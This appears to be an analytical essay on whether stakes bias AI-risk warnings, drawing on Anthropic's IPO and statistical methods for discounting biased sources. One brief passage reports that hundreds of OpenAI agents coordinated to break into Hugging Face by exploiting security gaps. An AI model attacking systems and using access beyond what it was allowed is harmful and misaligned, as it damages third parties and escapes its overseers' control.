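A stock market listing can reduce ordinary employees' financial stake in their company by letting them sell their shares. *Anthropic-IPO*, an article on the German site finanzen.net, notes that some employees could trade their shares from the first day. An employee who has sold her shares no longer loses money if what she says about AI lowers the share price, while one still waiting for shares to vest may lose them by resigning in protest.

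### How alarm could pay

Serazio thinks warnings raise the price, because nothing could seem more powerful than a technology that might end the human race. If AI can wipe out civilization, he says, it "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." He allows that the danger may be real, and says a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising".

In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, which the news site Zeteo published alongside an essay by Soares, Marx (2026) says that predictions of disaster generate press coverage and impress potential investors. Marx also says that the companies themselves are the greater threat, chiefly to the environment. Seymour, too, treats the warnings as a sales pitch, but does not doubt their sincerity. Warnings can bring in money even when the people making them are sincere.

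For a warning about AI's dangers to profit the person giving it, people have to hear it and infer that AI is capable, that inference has to attract more customers or investors than the danger puts off, and the person giving the warning has to share in the gain. Serazio makes a good case that people infer capability from danger. He says less about whether the appeal of that capability outweighs the fear, and his own research gives some reason to doubt that it does. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Some of them show AI organizing book clubs or writing children's fan letters. The companies seem to prefer a gentler message when they pay for airtime, though commercials aimed at households don't show what impresses investors.

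Another argument is that companies warn about AI because they want regulation that will keep out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture. Such rules can help an established company even if it must obey them too. Suppose a law required $50 million of safety testing before any company could release a powerful model. Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 according to *Anthropic-IPO*, could easily afford the testing, but a start-up with $20 million could not release one. Alexander, who rejects the theory in his newer blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it the most popular account of the companies' motives. He also describes a third account, in which talk of extinction takes up newspaper space that might otherwise go to plagiarism and water use.

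Individuals can profit from alarm even if companies do not. MIRI depends on donors who share its fears. Big Technology lists rewards open to whistleblowers, from podcasts to lobbying jobs, but these are mainly available to people who have already left a company. Leaving can reverse a person's incentives, because unvested shares give an employee a reason to stay quiet, while a new audience gives a former employee a reason to keep warning.

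The first of these pressures has a known price in at least one case. Astral Codex Ten says that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. He then founded a nonprofit that warns about AI. Its salary and publicity give him a stake in continued alarm, but he could not have been sure of either when he risked the equity. Career rewards therefore better explain why a whistleblower might not retract a warning than why he gave it.

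### Would the warnings work as a sales pitch?

If fear of extinction served the technology industry's interests, we would expect its executives to spread it. For *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (December 2024), the journalist Lovely checked public statements by the heads of the largest companies. Nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were then technology firms, and the market value of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models, had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years. Yet Lovely found only one current leader of a very large technology firm, Elon Musk, who explicitly said that AI could threaten human existence.

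Most of the others played down the danger or avoided discussing it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical", and in 2024 he still thought that nothing due in the next year came close to posing an existential risk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. There were partial exceptions. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed a statement that put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Sundar Pichai of Google spoke of humanity losing control of the technology.

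Lovely's evidence counts strongly against the idea that the whole industry profits from alarm. The people who sold chips and computing power to AI developers were among those who gained most from the boom, and they generally told the public not to worry. The evidence counts less against Serazio, whose argument is about the companies that build the most advanced models. Lovely notes that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could lead to human extinction. That fits Serazio's theory, but executives would also have said this if people who feared AI had founded or joined these companies to make it safer.

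Noah Smith, an economics blogger, thinks AI companies' warnings make a terrible sales pitch. He compares them to a salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly, paralyses its owner's family and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race. Smith would report the salesman to the FBI. He thinks the companies are more foolish to threaten people's jobs than to warn of extinction, because he takes the extinction warning to mean that their own version of AI is less likely to kill people and that regulation can reduce the danger. He believes the companies' fears are sincere and that this message will probably go down well with the public.

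Smith's argument does not rule out a commercial benefit, because a warning can shrink the market for AI and still help a company with a reputation for caution. Suppose Anthropic has 30 percent of a market worth $100 billion. If its warnings shrink the market to $90 billion but raise its share to 36 percent, its sales rise from $30 billion to $32.4 billion, while its less cautious rivals lose sales. Nobody has published evidence that customers behave like this, but the example shows that a listener cannot work out one company's stake from a warning's effect on the industry.

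Alexander says that such plots, if they existed, would be "incredibly dumb". The newsletter Big Technology notes that American politicians responded to the warnings in September 2026 by calling for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare their share sales. If the warnings were marketing, it concludes, they were "a massive failure". According to *Anthropic-IPO*, Anthropic has promised to pay about $901 billion, almost all of it for computing power and infrastructure. A pause that stopped its growth would leave it owing most of that money with much less revenue to pay it.

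The cost of a pause is also a good reply to the regulatory capture theory, but only for some kinds of regulation. A company that wanted to keep out start-ups would ask for expensive tests that it could easily pass, not a slowdown that stopped its own most advanced work. Yet The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that Amodei called on AI companies to slow down in September 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk later backed him. The theory would be more convincing if they had asked only for tests. It could still explain part of their behaviour if they expected governments to ignore the call for a slowdown and introduce the tests.

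Sources disagree about what Anthropic has asked governments for. Smith says that it has spent heavily on lobbying for greater government control of AI. Samin, a critic of the company, says in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* that it lobbied against regulation, including mandatory safety policies, and mostly did not support SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest AI models. If Samin is right, Anthropic is unlikely to have been using its warnings to obtain strict rules, although his account gives a different reason to distrust the company. Smith and Samin could both be partly right if Anthropic supported rules that would mainly burden others and opposed those that would burden itself. Finding out would require comparing its positions on particular bills.

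### What Anthropic told investors, and how they reacted

Marx and Serazio have investors in mind as the audience, and some evidence about investors has been available since October 2026. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would phrase the possible end of civilization as a risk to shareholders. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company shared this concern. The prospectus added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

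The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). This length is weak evidence about whether describing AI as dangerous helps the company commercially. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out, so Anthropic's lawyers have good reason to include extinction whether or not the executives believe in it or expect it to impress anyone.

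The risks Anthropic listed for investors are more informative. It warned that a serious safety incident at any leading AI company could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that would hurt Anthropic's business (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also warned that its own stance on safety could attract "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

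Some of that backlash had already happened. President Trump said in February that he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases. A company can therefore lose business over a safety position, though this one concerned surveillance and weapons, not extinction. This part of the prospectus also lists only risks, so it would not mention any customers Anthropic may have gained through its warnings.

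In the rest of the document, Anthropic could present itself as it wished. thezvi thinks it played the danger down "quite a lot". He found only brief mentions of existential risk, and thought the company wanted to sound as normal as it could while claiming a great mission. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing said little about the risks to everyone else. If talk of extinction impressed investors, Anthropic missed an obvious chance to use it when it was about to sell them $81 billion of shares. Serazio could point to the founders' letter to shareholders, where they write of AI that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". That sentence links danger with power, but in much milder terms than Amodei has used in public.

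Years of warnings from Anthropic's own leaders, and two months of headlines about extinction, did not frighten investors away from its shares. The company had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share but charged $83. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the IPO price, even though US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Coxon spent the day at a protest outside the company's headquarters.

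This does not show that the warnings attracted investors. Anthropic's sales had grown enormously within a year, and one analyst quoted by Khaleej Times thought some buyers did not want to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. The same article lists doomsday warnings among the effects of AI in a market where enthusiasm had cooled. Measuring the effect of the warnings would require comparing Anthropic with a similar company whose leaders had never given any, and no such company is available to investors.

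OpenAI may eventually provide a partial comparison. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026. In September, while Altman was warning about safety, OpenAI ruled out a listing that year. If he hoped that alarm would raise OpenAI's share price, it is odd that the company delayed selling shares just as the alarm peaked, though it may still gain from the publicity later.

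This evidence does not prove that warning about AI risk is a profitable way for the companies to promote themselves, and what Anthropic told its investors counts somewhat against that view. The case that optimists have more money at stake is stronger when comparing start-up founders with nonprofit staff than when comparing companies, because Anthropic's founders have enormous financial stakes and also hold alarming views about AI risk.

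### What both camps gain if AI seems powerful

Alarm and reassurance about AI have something in common, though the two views treat them as opposites. A writer in the British magazine Prospect says the distinction between AI's boosters and its doomers is less clear than it looks, because both "ultimately proclaim the technology's awesome power". In the same article, the linguist Emily Bender complains about how the news media decide who counts as an expert on AI. The writer says the media give people from the industry a respectful hearing, whether they are excited or terrified, while critics who doubt the industry's claims are ignored or treated as mere sceptics.

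A forum member reached a similar conclusion about money. Mechanize and MIRI can both pay people well because rich backers consider what they work on extremely important. The member thought the real inequality was between people with strong views about AI and people with strong views about malaria or factory farming. If everyone came to see AI as an ordinary technology, Barnett's shares and Yudkowsky's donations would both be at risk.

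This matters for the netting claim because an estimate of catastrophe combines a judgement about capability with a judgement about danger. In the simplest case, where only very powerful AI could cause the catastrophe,

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes very powerful) × P(catastrophe, if it does)

Suppose the correct figures are 40 percent and 10 percent, so the risk is their product, 4 percent. Both camps have an interest in AI seeming powerful, so both put the first figure at 80 percent. Their biases about danger are opposite, so the pessimist doubles the second figure to 20 percent and the optimist halves it to 5 percent. The pessimist then reports a risk of 16 percent and the optimist 4 percent.

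A listener who averages the two reports gets 10 percent. A more careful listener might instead use the figure that differs from each report by the same factor, which is 8 percent. This removes the opposed biases about danger, but the answer is still twice the correct one because both speakers doubled the chance that AI becomes very powerful. The optimist's report is exactly right because his two errors cancel.

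Not every optimist has this interest. Barnett thinks AI will transform the economy and that the fears about it are mistaken, while Seymour and Marx doubt the fears partly because they doubt what the companies say about the technology. Marx hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, whose listeners would probably be disappointed to hear that the companies had been right about superintelligence. Critics like him may be biased toward underestimating AI's capabilities, which would offset the opposite bias shared by the industry and its alarmed former employees. People who hear only from current and former AI developers will miss this offsetting bias.

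Outsiders can check some claims about capability without trusting an employee's opinion. Big Technology describes how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, with hundreds of them coordinating to exploit its security gaps. It takes more expertise to judge how far the abilities used in such an attack are from those a catastrophe would require, and most people with that expertise have worked in the industry.

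## Whether a full discount should move an estimate or widen it

A listener who accepts the parity claim may decide to discount both camps equally. The two discounts sometimes cancel and leave her estimate where it was, depending on the scale she uses and what she believed before she heard either camp.

### Equal on one scale only

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent and an optimist puts it at 0.1 percent. The plain average is about 25 percent. The listener could instead average the *log-odds*, which are the natural logarithms of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1, and 0.1 percent is odds of 1 to 999. The log-odds are 0 and −6.91, and their average is −3.45, which converts back to 3.1 percent.

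Suppose the listener thinks each speaker has distorted the odds by a factor of two, so she halves the pessimist's odds and doubles the optimist's. The log-odds average stays at 3.1 percent, because she has subtracted and added the same amount in log-odds, but the plain average falls to 17 percent. If she instead moves each figure 10 percentage points towards the other, the plain average stays the same and the log-odds average rises to 21 percent.

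| | Pessimist | Optimist | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 50% | 0.1% | 25% | 3.1% |
| Odds halved and doubled | 33% | 0.2% | 17% | 3.1% |
| Moved 10 points closer | 40% | 10.1% | 25% | 21% |

Anyone who says two discounts are equal therefore has to say on which scale. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues faced a similar choice in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (2009), when they corrected medical studies for bias. They measured each treatment's effect on a scale where they could reasonably assume that most biases are additive, which in their example was the logarithm of the odds ratio.

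There is a good argument for averaging log-odds in the AI dispute as well. Evidence multiplies odds, so a speaker who overrates the strength of an argument by some factor will overstate the odds by that factor. But a log-odds average gives great influence to anyone who names a tiny number. If the optimist had said 0.001 percent, the plain average would hardly have changed, while the log-odds average would have dropped from 3.1 percent to 0.3 percent. An optimist who said "zero" for emphasis would alone bring the log-odds average to zero.

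The plain average, 25 percent, is the right probability if the listener thinks that one speaker is exactly right and the other knows nothing, and she can't tell which is which. Log-odds suit her better if she thinks both speakers have looked at much the same evidence and distorted it. Turner and colleagues note that plain averaging of several opinions represents weaker knowledge than one person has, and that the logarithmic method represents stronger knowledge. They used neither, and where opinions diverge they prefer to show each person's result separately. A listener who has to make a decision sometimes needs a single estimate, and the calculations below use log-odds to produce one.

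### Shifting and widening

A listener who knows the size of a bias can correct for it. If she knew that the pessimist always quadrupled the odds, she would turn his odds of 1 to 1 into 1 to 4, or 20 percent, and trust the corrected figure as much as anyone's. Usually she knows only that he has a stake. Turner and colleagues say that a bias of unknown size calls for a wider interval as well as a shift. If she doesn't know the direction of the bias, she has no reason to shift the figure and should only give it less weight.

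The model from the house sale still works, with log-odds in place of pounds. Let t be the log-odds that an unbiased person with all the available evidence would give. Each report differs from t because of noise and bias. The listener treats an unknown bias as a further source of error, and if all the errors follow normal distributions, the variances add:

variance of a report = (noise spread)² + (bias spread)²

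*Spread* here means the standard deviation, so a value has about a two in three chance of lying within one spread of the centre. Each report gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance, and so does the listener's prior. Her new estimate is the weighted average of the prior and the reports, and its spread is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight.

For illustration, suppose her prior is centred on 1 percent, a log-odds of −4.60, with a spread of 1.5. She then thinks there is about a two in three chance that the right figure lies between 0.2 and 4.3 percent. Suppose also that each report has a noise spread of 1. If she trusts both speakers to be unbiased, the weights are 0.44 for the prior and 1 for each report:

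(0.44 × −4.60 + 1 × 0 + 1 × −6.91) / 2.44 = −3.66

This converts to 2.5 percent. The next table shows what happens when she allows for bias. A bias spread of 3 means she thinks the chance is about two in three that the speaker has distorted the odds by at most a factor of 20 in either direction.

| Bias spread, pessimist | Bias spread, optimist | New centre | New spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5% | 0.64 |
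| 3 | 3 | 1.4% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.8% | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5% | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.0% | 1.50 |

Equal discounts both widened the estimate and moved it. When the listener trusted both speakers, her prior supplied 18 percent of the total weight. After she discounted them, it supplied 69 percent and pulled the estimate back towards 1 percent. With the same spreads, a listener whose prior was 20 percent would arrive at 4.4 percent if she trusted both speakers and almost 12 percent if she discounted them equally. Equal discounts leave the centre of the estimate unchanged only for a listener whose prior was already at the log-odds midpoint, 3.1 percent.

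The last row of the table shows the dismissal claim in numbers. A full discount returns the estimate to the prior, here 1 percent with its original spread, not to the midpoint between the speakers.

The listener may also have some idea which way each report is biased. Suppose she expects that the pessimist has quadrupled the odds and the optimist has divided them by four, but is still unsure, with a bias spread of 3 around each guess. She moves the pessimist's figure down and the optimist's up by the same amount in log-odds. The two reports have equal weight, so these shifts cancel and the average of the reports stays at 3.1 percent.

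Allowing for bias in both speakers leaves the central estimate unchanged but makes it much less certain. If both speakers were unbiased, the average of their two reports would have a spread of 0.7, for a range of about 1.5 to 6 percent. If each speaker's bias has a spread of 3, the average has a spread of 2.2, and the range is 0.3 to 23 percent.

This assumes that the two biases are unrelated. For the extra uncertainty to disappear, whenever the pessimist exaggerated more than expected, the optimist would have to understate more than expected by the same amount. The netting claim requires this, but comparable stakes don't produce it. If both camps benefit when AI seems powerful, their biases will tend to rise and fall together, and averaging will remove less of the uncertainty. If the biases were perfectly correlated, the spread of the average would be 3.1.

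### A hundred speakers with one bias

People often respond to doubts about one expert by pointing to the many others who agree. Goldman uses the *likelihood ratio* to show when this helps. The ratio measures how much more likely someone is to make a statement if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert has an 80 percent chance of saying that AI risk is high if it is, and a 20 percent chance of saying so if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 4. A listener who started at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, would multiply those odds by 4 and reach even odds, or 50 percent.

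When a second expert agrees, Goldman multiplies the first ratio by another, which compares how probable that agreement is, given what the first expert said, if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. His example is a guru with slavish followers. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the second ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 50 percent. The ratio is also 1 if the follower agrees only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, as long as he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

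A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the hypothesis been false. She might, for example, have run her own experiment or checked the first expert's reasons for mistakes. If she would agree 90 percent of the time when the hypothesis is true and 60 percent when it is false, her agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5, which moves the listener from 50 to 60 percent. A fully independent expert of the same quality as the first would move the listener from 50 to 80 percent. Goldman adds that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of each other.

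Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's general principle about experts who are not independent. He argues that its formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption, and he gives a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Followers could matter, for example, if people choose their gurus carefully. A large following would then be some evidence that the guru is reliable, which would give the guru's own statement a higher likelihood ratio. It would be little evidence of reliability if people chose the guru because he already shared their fears or enthusiasm.

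Goldman points out that two experts in the same field are often influenced by the same third person or group, even when neither has influenced the other. In the AI dispute, researchers in each camp may have read the same essays, attended the same conferences and worked for the same few employers. Most of them are not blind followers of anyone, but they can still share a bias.

In the log-odds model, if n speakers have independent noise but share one bias, the average of their reports has this variance:

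(bias spread)² + (noise spread)² / n

More speakers reduce only the second term. With a bias spread of 3 and a noise spread of 1, the variance is 10 for one speaker, 9.1 for ten and 9.01 for a hundred. It never falls below 9, so a camp of any size gets at most one ninth of the weight of a single unbiased speaker.

Suppose the listener with the 1 percent prior hears a hundred pessimists say 50 percent and one optimist say 0.1 percent, and she uses a bias spread of 3 for each camp. She ends up at 44 percent if she treats the pessimists' biases as unrelated, but at only 1.5 percent if she recognizes that they share one bias. That is hardly more than the 1.4 percent she reached after hearing one pessimist. One speaker from a third group, just as biased as the pessimists but in an unrelated way, would add about nine times as much weight as the ninety-nine extra pessimists did.

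Medical researchers have the same difficulty. Turner and colleagues describe a model in which there is a limit to how precisely poor-quality trials can estimate a treatment's effect, because adding more of them does not reduce the uncertainty about the bias they share.

### When the prior came from the same people

The calculations so far keep the listener's prior fixed, as if she had formed it without help. But her 1 percent may have come from people she now distrusts, just as the figure in the lender's file came from the seller's agent.

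Suppose she once had a very open mind, with a belief centred on 10 percent and a spread of 3. She then read an article by an optimist who put the risk at 0.5 percent, and took it at face value, with a noise spread of 1.7. In the model, this moves her to about 1 percent with a spread of 1.5, which is the prior she brought to the new debate.

If she applies a bias spread of 3 to everyone with a stake, she should apply it to that article as well. Her prior then becomes 2.8 percent with a spread of 2.3. If she dismisses everyone completely, she should go back to 10 percent with a spread of 3. If she dismisses the current speakers but keeps her 1 percent prior, she has discounted unequally without noticing, because she still fully trusts the optimistic article.

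The listener also risks counting one source twice. If the old article's author belongs to the same camp as the optimist in the new debate, the two share a bias, and the optimist's report adds very little to what the listener took from the article.

Few people remember where their opinions came from well enough to do this calculation properly. Even those who do would have little left after removing everything they learned from interested parties, since hardly anyone forms a view about human extinction by AI without relying on other people. They could start instead from sources with no stake in AI, such as historians' figures on how often new technologies have caused disasters. Those figures would be less biased but less relevant, so an estimate based on them would also need a wide range.

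### What "wider" means for one event

A wider estimate is easy to picture when the unknown is the price of a house. It is less obvious what a 1 percent chance of catastrophe "with a wide spread" means, because catastrophe either happens or it doesn't, and someone who had to bet on it would need just one number.

One answer is that the spread describes how easily new evidence would move the listener. Suppose two people both centre their estimates on 1 percent, but one has a spread of 0.5 and the other a spread of 1.5, measured on a base-10 logarithmic scale. Both then read an unbiased report that they have good reason to trust. It puts the risk at 10 percent, with a noise spread of 1 on the same scale. The centre of the narrow estimate moves to 1.6 percent and that of the wide one to 5 percent, about three times as high.

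Curley (2007), in *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence*, makes a related distinction between the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one side, and its weight, which is how much justification it gives for believing anything at all. Two speakers who contradict each other can leave the balance where it would be if neither had spoken, but the listener has still heard evidence, and discounting it reduces its weight.

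The other answer is to replace the single probability with a range. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, traces part of this idea to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop. In Hooper's scheme, a witness might justify a belief of 0.6 in what he reports. The remaining 0.4 stays uncommitted and does not count as belief that he is wrong. If a second, independent witness justifies a belief of 0.5 in the same thing, the listener multiplies the uncommitted parts, 0.4 and 0.5, to get 0.2, and the combined belief is 0.8.

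Denœux's *Theory of belief functions* gives the example of a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A witness saw a man leaving in the dark, but the witness is drunk 20 percent of the time. The listener puts 0.8 on "Peter or John" and leaves 0.2 on all three suspects together. None of that 0.2 goes to Mary in particular, because the witness never accused her, so the probability that she did it could be anything from 0 to 0.2. In the AI dispute, people sometimes treat a reason to distrust a pessimist as a reason to believe the optimist. This is a mistake, because the distrusted part of the pessimist's testimony supports neither side.

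A range shows how much the listener doesn't know, but she may find it hard to act on. If a precaution would be worth taking at 10 percent but not at 1 percent, a range of 0 to 20 percent isn't enough for her to decide whether to take it. She would need a further rule, such as preparing for the worst figure in the range.

If she keeps a single probability, a wider spread of log-odds around a low estimate raises it. Suppose she thinks the right odds are equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than those for 1 percent. The two probabilities are about 9.2 percent and 0.1 percent, and their average is 4.6 percent. The average rises because a small probability has much more room above it than below it. With a normal distribution of log-odds centred on 1 percent and a spread of 1.5, the average probability is about 2.6 percent. She should use the average probability when she bets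 on a single event or buys insurance against it.

In the earlier example, the listener's estimate was centred on 2.5 percent when she trusted both speakers. Discounting them equally moved the centre to 1.4 percent, and dismissing both entirely moved it to 1 percent. The average probabilities in the three cases are 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6 percent. Total dismissal lowers the centre by more than half, but the greater spread offsets nearly all of the effect on the average, which is the probability she should act on. The closeness of the averages depends on these inputs. With the 20 percent prior, the average would have risen considerably, because both the centre and the spread increase.

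### How statisticians discount a source

Researchers in several fields have had to use information they only partly trusted. Three of their methods do what the log-odds model does in different ways.

Shafer's *discounting* comes from a theory of evidence that allows belief to remain uncommitted. Mercier, Quost and Denœux (2006), in *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework*, describe it with a discount rate between 0 and 1. At a rate of 0, the listener accepts the report unchanged, and at a rate of 1, the report leaves her in total ignorance. They credit the justification to the researcher Philippe Smets: a reliable source's report should be accepted, an unreliable source's report is irrelevant, and the discount rate reflects the listener's doubt about the source's reliability. In their example, a sensor gives an aeroplane and a rocket a 0.5 chance each. With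 a discount rate of 0.4, each gets 0.3, and the remaining 0.4 is left uncommitted among all the possibilities, including a helicopter, which wasn't in the sensor's report.

With a discount rate of 0.6, the pessimist's 50 percent becomes 0.2 for catastrophe, 0.2 for no catastrophe and 0.6 uncommitted. The optimist's 0.1 percent becomes almost nothing for catastrophe, 0.4 for no catastrophe and 0.6 uncommitted. The theory's usual rule for combining independent sources then gives a range of 13 to 52 percent for catastrophe. The calculation uses no prior, so a total discount would give a range of 0 to 100 percent instead of returning the listener to 1 percent.

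Cohen (2013), in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, shows that the method can be very sensitive to how much each source is discounted. One analyst looking at an object in an aerial photograph is 99 percent sure it is a field and gives 1 percent to a forest. Another, using different information, is 99 percent sure it is a building and also gives 1 percent to a forest. If the listener trusts both completely, the method makes her certain it is a forest, because each analyst has ruled out the other's preferred answer. If she discounts the first analyst by 1 percent and the second by 2 percent, she gives about 66 percent to the field and 32 percent to the building. If she discounts them by 29 and 30 percent, she gives about 42 percent to the field and 40 percent to the building.

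Discounts of 1 and 2 percent differ by one percentage point, as do discounts of 29 and 30 percent. But when two sources contradict each other almost completely, the ratio of the discounts determines which source prevails, and that ratio is 2 in the first case and barely above 1 in the second. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) raises the question of what proportion to use, since a cautious person might want to discount both sources. The formula does not answer it.

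The *power prior*, which Chen and Ibrahim (2000) described in *Power prior distributions for regression models*, lets a statistician use an old study in the analysis of a new one by raising the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. The same method works on a likelihood ratio. The expert's statement, with a ratio of 4, took the listener from 20 to 50 percent. Raising 4 to the power of one half gives 2, which would take her only to 33 percent. A power of 1 would give the expert full weight, and a power of 0 would make the ratio 1 and leave the listener at 20 percent. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* confirms that a power of 0 returns the initial prior.

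*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains that the power in effect scales the number of patients, so an old study of 200 patients with a power of 0.1 counts as 20. It also reports that the main criticism of the method is that the power is hard to choose. Statisticians can let the data help choose it, but Pawel, Aust and Held proved in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) that, in common cases, large amounts of conflicting data will drive the power to 0, while large amounts of agreeing data won't drive it to 1.

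Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, gives a formula for the power that leads to the best predictions. When the unknown is a single rate, such as the proportion of patients who recover, it is

a = 1 / (2ND + 1)

Here N is the number of old observations, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the old population differs from the new one. If the rate was 20 percent in the old population and is 10 percent in the new one, D is about 0.044. An old study of 100 patients is then worth about 10 new patients, and an old study of 1,000 is worth about 11. No old study of that population, however large, could be worth more than 11.3.

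Reznik's limit has the same form as the limit on a camp with a shared bias. In the log-odds model, a bias spread of 3 multiplies the variance of one report by 10, which is equivalent to raising its likelihood to the power 0.1. But a listener who applied that power to each of a hundred pessimists would count them as ten unbiased speakers and arrive at the mistaken 44 percent. The power has to shrink as the camp grows, to about 0.001 for a hundred speakers.

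Reznik also finds that using a large, incompatible old study at full weight is far worse than using none, and that giving all the old data a low weight works better than giving a small part of it full weight. By analogy, a listener would do better to hear many members of a camp and trust each a little than to trust one completely.

### What bias modelling did to a medical result

Turner and colleagues directly estimated the biases in eight studies of anti-D, an injection given during pregnancy to women with Rhesus-negative blood. It is meant to stop a woman carrying a Rhesus-positive baby from developing antibodies that may harm her next baby. The British health service had to decide whether to offer the injection routinely, but only one of the studies was a randomized trial. Many compared women who had the injection with women treated years earlier, and doses and populations varied.

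The researchers first wrote down the question that the health service needed to answer. For each study, they described an ideal version with no flaws in its conduct, then listed how the real study fell short of the ideal and how the ideal differed from the question. The researchers themselves served as the four assessors and considered each flaw separately. They asked what effect the flaw could have produced if the injection did nothing, and each marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the answer as not. They used a separate calculation for flaws, such as a different dose, that would make a real effect larger or smaller instead of adding a false one.

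Before the correction, the eight studies together gave an odds ratio of 0.28, meaning the injection cut the odds of developing antibodies by 72 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 0.46. After the correction, the odds ratio was 0.25 and the interval ran from 0.11 to 0.56. The correction moved the estimate by about 10 percent and almost tripled its variance, so the studies now carried only as much information as if they had recorded about 40 percent of their cases. The injection still appeared to work, since the whole interval was well below 1.

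Correcting for bias in this example mostly widened the estimate, and the small shift was in a direction a suspicious reader might not have guessed. Some flaws had made the injection look better than it was, and others had made it look worse. Correcting only the flaws that add a false effect moved the odds ratio slightly in the opposite direction, to 0.29. The largest and most precise study lost the most precision, and its standard error almost doubled. This fits the log-odds model, in which a bias of a given size matters most for sources that would otherwise have seemed very precise. A camp with hundreds of confident members in close agreement is in a similar position to that study.

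Turner and colleagues think they should probably have discounted the studies further. They treated the biases in different studies as unrelated, although they expected studies with similar designs to be wrong in similar ways.

### Is an invented spread false precision?

An opponent of this approach can fairly object that the bias spread of 3 is made up. Nobody has measured how far a stake in AI moves a person's estimate of extinction, and the table of results shows how much depends on the choice. A listener who gives the optimist a bias spread of 3 and the pessimist a bias spread of 1 gets 6.8 percent. If she swaps them, she gets 0.5 percent. Someone who already favours one camp could choose spreads that support it, and her preference would then look like a result of the calculation.

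But a listener who refuses to choose a bias spread still assumes one. Making no allowance for bias assumes a spread of 0, and dismissing everybody assumes an unlimited spread. Both are more extreme than 3 and no better supported by evidence. Turner and colleagues call it misleading to report an interval that allows only for random error when one suspects bias too.

The gap between the two reports is also evidence about how wide the listener's estimate should be. Cohen objects that Shafer's method makes her judge the sources' reliability as if she had not yet heard their reports, whereas people ordinarily trust two witnesses less when they flatly contradict each other. The gap between 50 percent and 0.1 percent is 6.9 in log-odds. If both speakers were unbiased with a noise spread of 1, a gap that large would occur about once in a million cases, but adding a bias spread of 3 to each would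 make it occur in about one case in eight. So the estimate of 2.5 percent with a spread of 0.64, which came from trusting both speakers, is the least believable row in the table. The gap could also come from honest error larger than the listener assumed. In either case she should widen her estimate, but she can't tell from the gap which speaker is further from the truth.

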